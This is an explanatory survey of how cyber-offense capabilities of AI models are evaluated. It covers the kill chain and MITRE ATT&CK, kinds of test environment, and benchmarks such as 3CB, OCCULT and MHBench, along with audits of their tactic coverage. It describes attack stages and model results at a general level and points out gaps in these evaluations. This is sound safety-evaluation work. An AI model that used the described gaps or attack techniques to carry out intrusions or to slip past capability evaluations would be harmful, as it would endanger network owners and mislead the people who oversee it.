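# Coverage and realism of cyber-offense evaluation environments for AI models

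## Attack frameworks and test environments

Cyber-offense evaluations test how well an AI model can carry out all or part of a cyberattack. Model developers, government institutes and academic researchers run them in closed environments set up for the purpose. The tests range from quizzes on security knowledge to exercises in which the model has to break into and move through a network of several machines. Developers use the results partly to judge whether a model needs extra safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, developers mostly watch for whether a model can give serious help to people with little expertise and whether it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

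A score on a cyber-offense test means little unless the reader knows which part of an attack the test represents. Security professionals divide attacks into parts using two standard frameworks, the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, and AI developers now also use both to work out how someone might misuse a model.

### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the effect of a strike. The three worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and wrote for people defending networks against patient, well-funded intruders. Their version has seven stages:

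1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote-control program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) in a form fit for sending, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
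4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a flaw in an application or operating system, sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: a backdoor goes onto the machine, so that the attacker can stay.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to a server that the attacker runs.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do. Typically that means copying data out, but it can also mean damaging systems or using the machine as a stepping stone to others.

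An attacker has to get through every stage in order, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. For the same reason, a model that is excellent at exploitation but poor at every other stage cannot carry out an attack alone.

The chain is also too coarse to show what a model can do once it has a foothold (the first access inside a network). Six of its seven stages cover getting in and keeping a connection open. The last covers almost everything an intruder does afterwards, including lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

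### The ATT&CK matrix

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to an internal project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE draws mainly on public incident reports and updates the catalogue twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The catalogue therefore probably has less information on attacks that nobody reports.

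A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a particular way of reaching it. For example, Persistence is the tactic of keeping a foothold. One of its techniques is Scheduled Task/Job, in which the attacker uses the computer's own timer for routine jobs to start a malicious program repeatedly. Each tactic heads a column in the matrix, with its techniques listed below. Many techniques have sub-techniques. The most specific level is the procedure, which is exactly how a given group used a technique on a given occasion.

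Tactics work as tags, so one technique can appear in several columns. Some forms of Scheduled Task/Job, for example, can also be used to gain higher privileges. A labeller who tags a test task with every tactic that could apply will therefore report wider coverage than one who tags only the tactic the task depends on.

Unlike the kill chain, which is a sequence, ATT&CK has no fixed order. MITRE says tactics "may not all occur in a single intrusion" because an attacker's goals change. An intruder might explore one machine, steal a password, move to a second machine and start exploring again. ATT&CK has a term for each of these moves but does not record whether one led to the next. A set of unconnected tasks could therefore cover every ATT&CK tactic without including a complete attack.

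MITRE now lists fifteen tactics for company networks:

| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning |
| Resource Development | Tools, accounts or servers to work with |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
| Stealth | To hide and look normal (part of Defense Evasion until April 2026) |
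| Defense Impairment | To break security tools (part of Defense Evasion until April 2026) |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | To learn what the network contains |
| Lateral Movement | To reach further machines |
| Collection | To gather data of interest |
| Command and Control | To direct compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | To get data out |
| Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy |

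Studies of AI benchmarks from 2025 used a version of MITRE's ATT&CK matrix with fourteen tactics. Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, raised the number to fifteen by splitting Defense Evasion. That tactic had covered almost anything an intruder did to avoid notice. The definition published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, included both disabling security software and disguising data and scripts. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version, 20, keeps the fifteen tactics and has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also adds techniques that involve AI.

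Older coverage percentages therefore need some care. Suppose a benchmark covered 7 of the 14 old tactics (50%), including Defense Evasion. Under the new matrix, the same tasks cover 7 of 15 (47%) if all the evasion tasks concern hiding, and 8 of 15 (53%) if some of them disable defences. Someone has to check the tasks to find out which figure applies, because the published percentage is 50% in both cases. Defense Evasion was also a large tactic, with 44 techniques in version 16.1 against 9 for Lateral Movement, according to a table from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre.

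Stealth now has TA0005, the identifier that used to belong to Defense Evasion, so a conversion script that matches identifiers will wrongly file an old task about switching off antivirus software under Stealth. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* guides the security company's customers through relabelling their own rules. Researchers can still fairly compare figures computed on the same old version with one another, but not reliably with figures from the new version.

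Even within a single version of ATT&CK, "coverage" can mean several things. Nine tasks, each on a different Defense Evasion technique, would have covered nine techniques but only one tactic. A single task also leaves much of a technique untested. Strom and colleagues note that an intruder can learn a computer's network settings through more than one command, and that nobody can list all the procedures for a technique in advance. They call covering every technique unrealistic and warn defenders against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, which seems to apply equally to people who build tests.

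### Kinds of test

In the simplest tests, the model only answers questions. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of SecQA, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from one textbook, and WMDP, whose cyber questions range from reconnaissance to what follows a break-in. These benchmarks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. But the model never operates a computer system, and if the questions are public, they may have been in its training data.

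A model solves a capture-the-flag (CTF) task by finding a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, website or encrypted file. This makes grading almost trivial, which is a large part of the format's appeal. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the model knows exactly what it is looking for, while a real intruder faces much more ambiguity, and that training data may include published solutions. Missotten and colleagues add that CTF tasks often contain explicit hints and have flaws far more obvious than those in working systems.

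The next type of environment is a single vulnerable machine. The model has to find out what software the machine is running, break in through it and often gain administrator privileges. Training platforms such as Hack The Box and VulnHub offer many of these machines. They overlap with CTF tasks, since they often hide flags too, and the Forum counts Hack The Box exercises as CTFs. Unlike the simpler CTF tasks, they involve several steps that depend on one another, but there are still no other machines to attack after the first is compromised.

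A cyber range is a network of several machines in which a model can carry an attack from one to the next while testers check how far it gets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses two ranges, a company network whose attack takes 32 steps and an industrial control system whose attack takes 7. The institute began by adapting public CTF tasks but moved on because they were too simple and gave a poor picture of defensive monitoring, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its own ranges include different operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Not every range includes all of these, and the Forum lists the absence of defenders as a general weakness of ranges.

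This ordering is by complexity, which differs somewhat from difficulty. A model could fail to solve a hard cryptography puzzle yet easily compromise a badly protected network.

### Simulation and emulation

A test network can be a simulation, which models the network in a computer's memory, or an emulation, which uses virtual machines running real operating systems and software. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides both for the same set of scenarios. It is designed to train reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, but the distinction between simulation and emulation also applies to language models.

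The simulator represents each machine as a row of values that records its address, its operating system, the services it runs, and whether the attacker has discovered or compromised it. The agent chooses from seven kinds of action, such as scanning a machine or running a listed exploit, and the program updates the row. The simulator models nothing else, which makes it fast enough to run 256 environments in parallel.

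The drawback is what researchers call the reality gap. In the simulator, an exploit works whenever the matching service is running, although a real service might be patched or configured in a way that blocks it. The agent cannot store a password it finds and use it elsewhere, and no defender responds to its attacks. Similarly, CybORG, an environment for training automated defenders, lacks some actions that human defenders would have, as *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes.

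The emulated version runs actual Linux and Windows machines with vulnerable services, so an attack succeeds only if it works on them. It is slower and harder to scale than the simulator. Janisch and colleagues showed that an agent trained in the simulator could operate in the emulator, and took this as evidence that the simulator was realistic. This evidence is fairly weak because the emulator accepts the same seven kinds of action, translates each into a command for a standard penetration-testing toolkit, and offers only five exploitable services. The experiment shows that the two versions are consistent with each other, but not how well either matches a company's network.

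Real software and freedom of action are thus different properties. A language model with a command line on an emulated machine has both, and can try things the designers never thought of, which is hard to do in a simulation with a fixed menu of actions. People often call a cyber range a "simulated network" even when it consists of virtual machines and is, strictly, an emulation.

### Number, coverage and realism

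Three properties of a test suite are easy to confuse: how many tasks it has, how many kinds of attacker behaviour those tasks represent, and how closely each task resembles a real intrusion. A suite can rate high on one and low on the others.

Suppose one team writes ten web puzzles, each a small site with the same type of flaw in its login form. The sites are nearly identical except for their names and colours. A second team builds one network of three machines, where the model must break into a web server, look around, find a password, use it to reach a file server, gather some documents and copy them out.

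The first team's ten puzzles cover one of fifteen tactics, Initial Access. The second team's single task, a network, covers six: Initial Access, Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Collection and Exfiltration. A combined suite of all eleven tasks would cover six tactics, but ten of the tasks would still test the same trick. A reader who saw only one of these facts would be misled, so evaluators need to state whether a coverage figure counts tactics, techniques or shares of tasks.

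Better coverage does not necessarily make an environment more realistic. The second team's network may have a password in a file named "passwords", no one monitoring it, and the same version of Linux on every machine. One of the ten puzzles might be an exact copy of a product that thousands of companies use. The network would then have better coverage, but breaking into the puzzle would be more realistic.

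The scores can also differ. A model that solves nine of ten puzzles scores 90%. If the same model breaks into the web server but fails to find the password, it scores zero on the network under a rule that counts only finished attacks, even though the break-in is what the puzzles reward.

Published tests show the same contrast in scale. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the AI Security Institute's suite of 95 narrow tasks, which the institute uses alongside a single 32-step company network. Unlike the narrow tasks, the network requires a model to carry what it learned in one step into the next.

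Missotten and colleagues distinguish two of these counts by defining an environment as one scenario and a target as a machine that the model can reach within it. They warn that a large number of environments can still be repetitive and isolated, and that good coverage does not guarantee realistic tasks. To measure realism, they assume that it rises with the amount of lateral movement an environment allows. This is partly reasonable, since real intruders rarely stop at one machine, but a network of fifty identical, undefended machines would still score higher than a single well-defended server.

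## Benchmarks designed from an attack framework

A test designer who wants wide coverage can start from an attack framework and write tasks to fit it, instead of collecting puzzles and sorting them into tactics afterwards. AI developers already use these frameworks at an earlier step, in threat models, which describe who might misuse an AI model, how they would do it and what harm would follow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often lay out the attack as a kill chain, describe the attacker's behaviour with ATT&CK, and sort the threats by type with STRIDE. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources, and build scenarios from past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that attackers find hardest, because help from a model would matter most there.

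How to turn a threat model into a test is less settled. The Forum advises firms to "consider" mapping their threat models to evaluations, and its example of a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in open-source software. An attacker could use that skill, but it doesn't correspond to any ATT&CK tactic. Some thresholds for extra safeguards concern whole attacks. Meta's first threshold, for example, is the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected, corporate-scale environment. A benchmark made of separate tasks gives only indirect evidence about whether a model meets such a threshold, even if the tasks cover an entire framework.

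### One challenge per technique

Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) drew most directly on an attack framework in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, writing 15 new challenges that were each based on an ATT&CK technique or sub-technique. They argued that some existing benchmarks were presented as measures of general cyber ability but tested only part of it, and that many used public puzzles that models could have memorised.

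Each challenge runs in one or more containers (small isolated systems that share a computer). The model types commands into a terminal until it finds a flag or runs out of turns. In the Lateral Movement challenge, it must take over an existing connection to a second machine and read a file there. In the Discovery challenge, it must find all the users of a machine, including a deleted one. The team published 11 challenges and withheld the four most difficult, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep some out of future models' training data.

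To choose the techniques, the team rated every entry in the matrix on two three-point scales, one for priority, from "do not implement" to "strongly consider using", and one for how hard the technique would be to simulate. The easiest techniques needed no simulated organisation, network traffic or people. The next group needed extra machines, traffic or hardware. The hardest needed simulated human behaviour, and the team expected these to raise legal problems too.

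This is a sensible way to build a first version, but it favours techniques that fit in a container. The one phishing challenge, for example, is correctly labelled Initial Access but leaves out the part of phishing that depends on the victim. The target opens every link that arrives by email, and the model has this information in advance. The model has to set up a server and get the target to visit it, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

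Anurin and colleagues used version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. Even if 3CB's 15 challenges all use different techniques, they represent about 7% of the techniques, or about 2% of all 637 entries. The challenges do cover almost all of the tactics. The team acknowledges the gap in techniques and invites others to help fill it, but it also describes 3CB as the first benchmark "designed to represent all skills relevant to the cyber offense domain", which is defensible only for tactics.

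The 3CB team reports that its challenges cover all 14 ATT&CK tactics, but its list of challenges covers only 13, with nothing under Resource Development. The discrepancy probably comes from a challenge called "sign", in which the model creates a signing key, signs a program with it and submits the program to a checker. This challenge is under Defense Evasion in the list, but in the results it is T1587 (Develop Capabilities), a Resource Development technique. Either label is plausible, since an attacker prepares a signed program in advance and uses it to look trustworthy later. Another challenge, "binpwn", is under Privilege Escalation in the list, but in the results it is T1552, a Credential Access technique. Two of the 15 challenges therefore have conflicting labels, and 3CB covers 13 or 14 tactics depending on which label is used for "sign".

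The results are also weak evidence about any single tactic, because most tactics have only one challenge. The team tested 14 models in 80 configurations, running each variation at least ten times, and counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average success rate of 59%. It solved one of the Defense Evasion challenges every time, while GPT-4o solved it 43% of the time. But GPT-4o solved the Execution challenge, which Sonnet never did. GPT-4o's completion rate was also 24.7 percentage points higher when it formatted its commands in XML than when it used JSON, a difference unrelated to hacking. A model that fails the Lateral Movement challenge might be bad at lateral movement, at this particular challenge or at the required format. Several challenges per tactic would help separate these explanations.

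### Knowledge, data analysis and simulation

MITRE has built its own tests on ATT&CK, the framework it maintains. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for evaluating language models on offensive cyber operations and tries it with three very different benchmarks. The team wanted to avoid all-or-nothing tests, such as CTF tasks, and to express results in terms of actual threats. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), an earlier conference talk by the same team, explains that the designers classify each test case by the area of offensive capability, how an attacker would use the model, and how much reasoning the task demands. ATT&CK is therefore only one part of the design, and the three benchmarks relate to it quite differently.

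The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), a set of multiple-choice questions built around an attack scenario, has the closest link to the attack framework. A specialist in red teaming (testing systems by attacking them with permission) writes the questions, and software then varies the details so that memorised answers are less useful. According to the 2024 talk, one scenario, about taking control of a company's whole Windows network, covers all 14 tactics and 46 "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), a unit that mixes three levels of the catalogue. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* describes the 2025 version as 30 questions on 44 techniques, alongside a longer set called TACTL-183. Because there are fewer questions than techniques, some questions must cover several techniques, and a wrong answer to one of those doesn't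 show which technique the model failed to understand.

The second benchmark, BloodHound Equivalency, takes its tasks from BloodHound, a program that attackers and defenders use to analyse Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company network. BloodHound finds, for example, which groups the most valuable accounts belong to. The test software generates a random, synthetic directory and runs 12 of BloodHound's standard queries on it. The language model receives the same data, about 32,000 tokens per query on average, with a plain English description of each query. Its score depends on how many of the items in its answer also appear in BloodHound's.

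Most of this is analysis that an intruder would do during ATT&CK's Discovery tactic, but the model neither collects the data nor acts on the answer. A high score would mean that a model can do by reading the data what a free tool already does by querying a database, which is useful to know but only modest evidence of danger.

In the third benchmark, the model acts inside CyberLayer, MITRE's network simulator. CyberLayer generates networks with varying layouts, users, files and firewall rules, from a single subnet to several connected companies. It offers more than 60 actions based on real tools, compared with seven in NASimEmu, but the model can still only choose from a fixed list. In one test from the 2024 talk, the model had to get from one named machine to another without guidance. The team ran each model 15 times and counted the actions it needed, with fewer being better. The task corresponds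 to Lateral Movement and any Discovery needed on the way.

Counting actions gives a finer measure than pass or fail, which was one of the aims. MITRE intends skills learned in CyberLayer to transfer one-to-one to live exercises, but Kouremetis and colleagues would need results from matching real networks to demonstrate that transfer.

OCCULT's claim to cover all 14 tactics rests on multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to carry out an attack. The worm test in the simulator concentrates on movement through a network. The questions also quickly became easy. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, answered more than 90% of them correctly, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. On the simulator test, Kouremetis and colleagues report marked improvement from newer models in Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral families.

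### Starting from recorded misuse

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined the kill chain with evidence about what attackers do. They argue that advanced attacks are rare partly because some stages take months of skilled work, and that the main danger from AI is that it could make those stages cheap. They propose tracking what each stage of a set of typical attacks costs the attacker, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

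The method has four stages:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each.
3. Select or build tests of whether a model can get through those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and estimate how far the model would reduce the attacker's costs.

For the first stage, the team analysed over 12,000 instances of attackers trying to use AI, from more than 20 countries, along with Google's records of conventional attacks. Each instance is an attempt to use AI rather than a separate attack. Examples include looking up published vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and searching stolen data for sensitive documents. One of the main sources was known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini. Such records are much better evidence than guesswork, but they show what attackers thought a model of the time could help with, and they don't cover the same groups'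 use of other companies' models.

The team selected seven types of attack for being common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web application
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages
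- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker

These categories overlap. Phishing is a way to reach a victim, SQL injection is a kind of flaw, and "zero-day" means that nobody has had a chance to fix the flaw. An attack that emails malware exploiting an unknown flaw would fit three of the seven. The team's later bottleneck analysis and chart of possible cost reductions both leave out cross-site scripting.

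To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive-security experts at Google about 13 famous attacks, among them Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how much work and money it would take a median-skilled Google security expert to repeat each stage without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and reconnaissance in seven. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from ten people at one company and a single attack can change them a lot. Without the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%.

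The team then took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Because the team matched existing challenges to the bottlenecks, the benchmark could test only what the library covered. Some challenges involve finding and exploiting a flaw in one service or machine, some involve avoiding detection, and some take place in simulated networks. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and passed if the flag appeared anywhere in its commands, their output or its text.

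Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, which solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved both of the trivial warm-up tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational-security tasks (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on malware development, 11.11% on reconnaissance and 6.25% on exploitation. It often made small syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or repeated minor variations of a failed attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. These results are from early 2025 and don't show what current models can do.

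The percentages come from small counts. If each challenge belongs to only one skill group, the only whole numbers that fit are 6 of 15 for operational security, 3 of 10 for malware development, 1 of 9 for reconnaissance and 1 of 16 for exploitation. On those counts, the model solved one task each in reconnaissance and exploitation, so the difference between 11.11% and 6.25% comes only from the sizes of the groups. The lead for operational security is more substantial, and the team suggests that those tasks depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. The tasks may also have been easier, but readers can't check this because the team reports results by skill and by difficulty but not by the two together.

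The table below uses the published tables to compare where attackers spend their effort with what the challenges test. The task numbers come from the calculations above, and the match between stages and skill groups is approximate.

| Kill-chain stage | Average share of attack cost | Techniques listed | Closest group of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 5 | Reconnaissance (9 tasks) |
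| Weaponization | 35.9% | 4 | Malware development (10 tasks) |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 | None |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 8 | Exploitation (16 tasks) |
| Installation | 3.2% | 3 | Operational security (15 tasks, shared with the next stage) |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 4 | Operational security (shared) |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 4 | None |

Every stage has techniques listed, but delivery and actions on objectives have no results of their own. Delivery has less coverage than its four techniques suggest, because two of them, gaining higher privileges through an exploit and modifying a system process, are things an intruder does after getting in. The other two are cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks. The list omits denial of service and phishing, although phishing is the first of the seven attack types and the records of misuse include attackers polishing their emails.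 All four techniques under actions on objectives are ways of getting data out, so the stage has none for wrecking or shutting down a system. The team calls its list representative, so a few of the 50 challenges may use techniques that are not on it.

Exploitation has the most listed techniques and the largest group of tasks, yet it accounts for under a tenth of the estimated cost. Some of this mismatch may come from labeling, since the exploitation group includes writing exploits, which the experts in the cost survey may have counted as weaponization. But a CTF library will also naturally contain many exploitation puzzles, and the team itself criticizes existing evaluations for concentrating on exploitation at the expense of evasion and persistence. Its 15 operational-security tasks partly correct this imbalance.

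The published work does not complete the final stage. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to score how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, and they proposed measures such as time to completion, compared with a human baseline. They mainly report the share of challenges solved, with a chart of possible savings by attack type and stage. Converting a result such as "solved 3 of 10 malware tasks" into money or time saved requires further assumptions about how closely the tasks resemble an attacker's work.

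### Loose labels

These three benchmarks mostly use the frameworks' own terms. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) is less careful. It tests language models, and agent systems built on them, on penetration testing, mainly using practice machines from Hack The Box and Metasploitable. It sorts its tasks into seven categories and calls all of them ATT&CK tactics, but only Reconnaissance is one. Credential Attacks is close to the tactic Credential Access. Man-in-the-Middle corresponds to a single technique, while Post-Exploitation covers several tactics. Exploitation and Web Exploitation describe methods, whereas a tactic is a goal. Active Directory Attacks is named after a product that attackers target. The labels therefore can't be used to calculate how many of ATT&CK's 14 tactics the tasks cover, and it would be wrong to count them as seven.

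An appendix to the study helps by giving the correct names of most tactics and linking each of the seven categories to sample techniques, but it introduces other problems. It lists the same technique, exploiting a public-facing application, under both Exploitation and Web Exploitation. It also gives PowerShell the identifier T1059.004, which belongs to Unix Shell in MITRE's catalogue. Huang and colleagues say that the tasks reach "nearly all major MITRE ATT&CK phases", but none of the sample techniques comes under Discovery, Command and Control, Exfiltration or Impact.

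GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both completed 100% of the Active Directory subtasks in *From Capabilities to Performance*, but this doesn't show that they can take over Active Directory, the system at the centre of most company networks. The study's detailed description of this category is of a practice website whose search function imitated a staff directory. The model helped to exploit a flaw in the search function and extract a password, which is a real web-security skill but involves no Windows network. The categories need new labels before anyone compares them with another benchmark's, but the results are still informative about how the systems fail. For example, all six systems scored zero on intercepting live traffic.

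### What a label guarantees

A label that the designer assigns while writing a task, even if correct, shows only what the designer intended the task to test. Labels are still useful because they let other people see which tactics a suite leaves out. They also make claims about coverage specific enough to be proven wrong, as with the missing tactic in 3CB.

Building a challenge around an attack technique does not guarantee that a model needs the technique to solve it. Anurin and colleagues say that completing a 3CB challenge accurately reflects the ability to apply its technique. They also count it as a strength that a model can take multiple paths to the flag. Both claims can be true only if every path requires the technique, and a designer can't be sure of that in advance because a capable model may find a path the designer never considered. 3CB and the DeepMind benchmark both score by checking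 for the flag, so somebody has to read the record of what the model did to tell whether it used the technique.

Recorded attacks avoid this problem because they have already happened, so the techniques are certain to be present. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), models search a database of Windows event logs for malicious events. The logs contain 106 attack procedures, which represent 86 sub-techniques across 12 tactics. This scale is easier to reach with recordings, since designers don't have to build a working environment for each attack. However, the model plays the defender, so despite its much wider coverage, the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether a model could carry out the attacks.

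ATT&CK has no label for some abilities. When Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto it, all of them fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent running a whole attack and changing course without human help. Working through the matrix technique by technique will therefore not prompt a designer to test for this ability. Irregular's later *CyScenarioBench* tries to address this gap. It argues that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way each step depends on earlier ones, and it distinguishes between single tasks, attack paths and whole campaigns.

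## Audits that map existing benchmarks onto ATT&CK

Most benchmark designers did not start from an attack framework, so comparing their coverage requires labeling the tasks afterwards. Missotten and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in a peer-reviewed security workshop paper from December 2025, and concluded that the benchmarks underrepresent what attackers do after getting in. Their figures are useful for comparison, but they support that conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests, because it depends largely on which tactics count as "after getting in" and on an old estimate of how attackers spend their time.

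### The six benchmarks

*NYU CTF Bench* has by far the most environments. It contains 200 puzzles from New York University's annual hacking competition, packaged to run in containers (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). Just over half are about cryptography (52) or reverse engineering (51), which means working out what a compiled program does. Another 39 are "pwn" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a program, typically in how it handles memory. The rest are web, forensics and miscellaneous puzzles. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that 192 of the 200 still start.

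*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) presents AI-Pentest-Benchmark, which uses 13 practice machines from VulnHub. The researchers used public walkthroughs to divide the attack on each machine into steps, 152 in all. People typed in the commands the model suggested. If the model still failed a step after a set number of attempts, usually five, they gave it the answer and went on to the next. Every step therefore has its own result, including late steps the model would never have reached alone.

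3CB, with its 15 challenges built around single techniques, is also in the audit. The remaining three benchmarks use networks:

- GoAD (Game of Active Directory) is a deliberately vulnerable Windows network. Two researchers, Happe and Cito, used it for "assumed breach" tests, in which the attacker starts inside the network.
- AutoAttacker's test environment connects several machines. Its designers acknowledged that they had weakened the machines on purpose so that attacks could succeed.
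- MHBench imitates company networks, some of them based on real breaches. The version in the audit has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, none running Windows.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of MHBench with 40 networks. One environment is based on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The attackers broke into two web servers through a publicly known flaw, found plain-text passwords on one of them, and used these to get into database servers and copy data from 48 databases. All of MHBench's attacks rely on known vulnerabilities, so it does not test whether a model can discover new ones.

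### Shares of tasks

For five of the benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues used ATT&CK techniques, tactics or "related concepts" that the benchmarks' authors had specified. They labelled MHBench themselves from the descriptions in its paper, because Singer and colleagues had not yet published a mapping or their code. The code is now public, so other researchers could check those labels.

The audit gives each benchmark 14 percentages that add up to 100, one for each tactic in the version of ATT&CK then in use. Missotten and colleagues then total the percentages for two groups of tactics. "Initial compromise" consists of Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. "Post-compromise" consists of Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection, which all require a foothold. The team leaves the other seven tactics out of both groups because, it argues, they usually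 begin at or soon after the break-in and can recur throughout an attack.

For MHBench, for example, the initial-compromise share is 17%, the sum of Reconnaissance (11%), Resource Development (0%) and Initial Access (6%). The post-compromise share is 42%, the sum of Persistence (0%), Privilege Escalation (21%), Lateral Movement (11%) and Collection (10%). The table also gives the remainder, the share for Lateral Movement alone, and what each column would be if a benchmark spread its tasks evenly over the 14 tactics.

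| Benchmark | Initial compromise (3 tactics) | Post-compromise (4 tactics) | Other 7 tactics | Lateral Movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 16% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 68% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 54% | 7% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 44% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 41% | 11% |
| Even spread | 21% | 29% | 50% | 7% |

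These percentages are shares of each benchmark's own tasks, so they don't show how many tasks there are or how hard they are. AI-Pentest-Benchmark's 15% for Privilege Escalation represents 22 steps, while 3CB's 13% for the same tactic represents two challenges. Every value in GoAD's row is 0%, 10% or 40%, so the row could be based on as few as ten labels, with only one for Lateral Movement. AutoAttacker's row is consistent with a total of 18 labels. With totals this small, changing one label can shift a tactic's share by five to ten percentage points.

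A change of this kind matters for 3CB because "binpwn" has conflicting labels. The audit's row matches the Privilege Escalation label, under which 5 of the 15 challenges (33%) are post-compromise. Under the Credential Access label, the count is 4 (27%), and the post-compromise share falls from above an even spread to below it.

### Labels that fit badly

The five sets of author-supplied labels differ greatly in kind. 3CB included ATT&CK labels in its design from the start. AI-Pentest-Benchmark has no ATT&CK labels; Isozaki and colleagues instead sorted its steps into four categories from PentestGPT, an earlier hacking assistant: reconnaissance (72 steps), exploitation (44), privilege escalation (22) and general techniques (14).

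Two of these categories share a name with an ATT&CK tactic, and their proportions match the audit's figures of 47% for Reconnaissance and 15% for Privilege Escalation. The other 58 steps match no single tactic. In the audit, the same proportion of the benchmark (38%) is split among Initial Access, Execution, Credential Access and Resource Development, so Missotten and colleagues presumably had to sort these steps themselves.

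PentestGPT's scheme and ATT&CK also define reconnaissance differently. PentestGPT's definition includes every kind of enumeration, which means listing the services, files or users on a system. Isozaki and colleagues mention that one machine requires enumeration "in the shell" (from a command line on the target). ATT&CK would normally class this as Discovery, because the attacker is already inside. The audit records 0% for Discovery in this benchmark, so its 47% for Reconnaissance, and therefore the 69% for initial compromise, is probably somewhat too high.

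The problem is more serious for NYU CTF Bench, because Shao and colleagues classify its puzzles by type, such as "crypto" or "web", and not by ATT&CK technique. The technique labels appear in later work on AI agents that solve the puzzles. *CRAKEN* (2025), which shares several authors with the benchmark, lists 211 of these labels and credits them to D-CIPHER, another such agent. Counting each label under every tactic its technique belonged to at the time reproduces the audit's row to within one percentage point, so the audit probably used these labels. The row would then show shares of labels rather than tasks, since a technique listed under three tactics counts three times.

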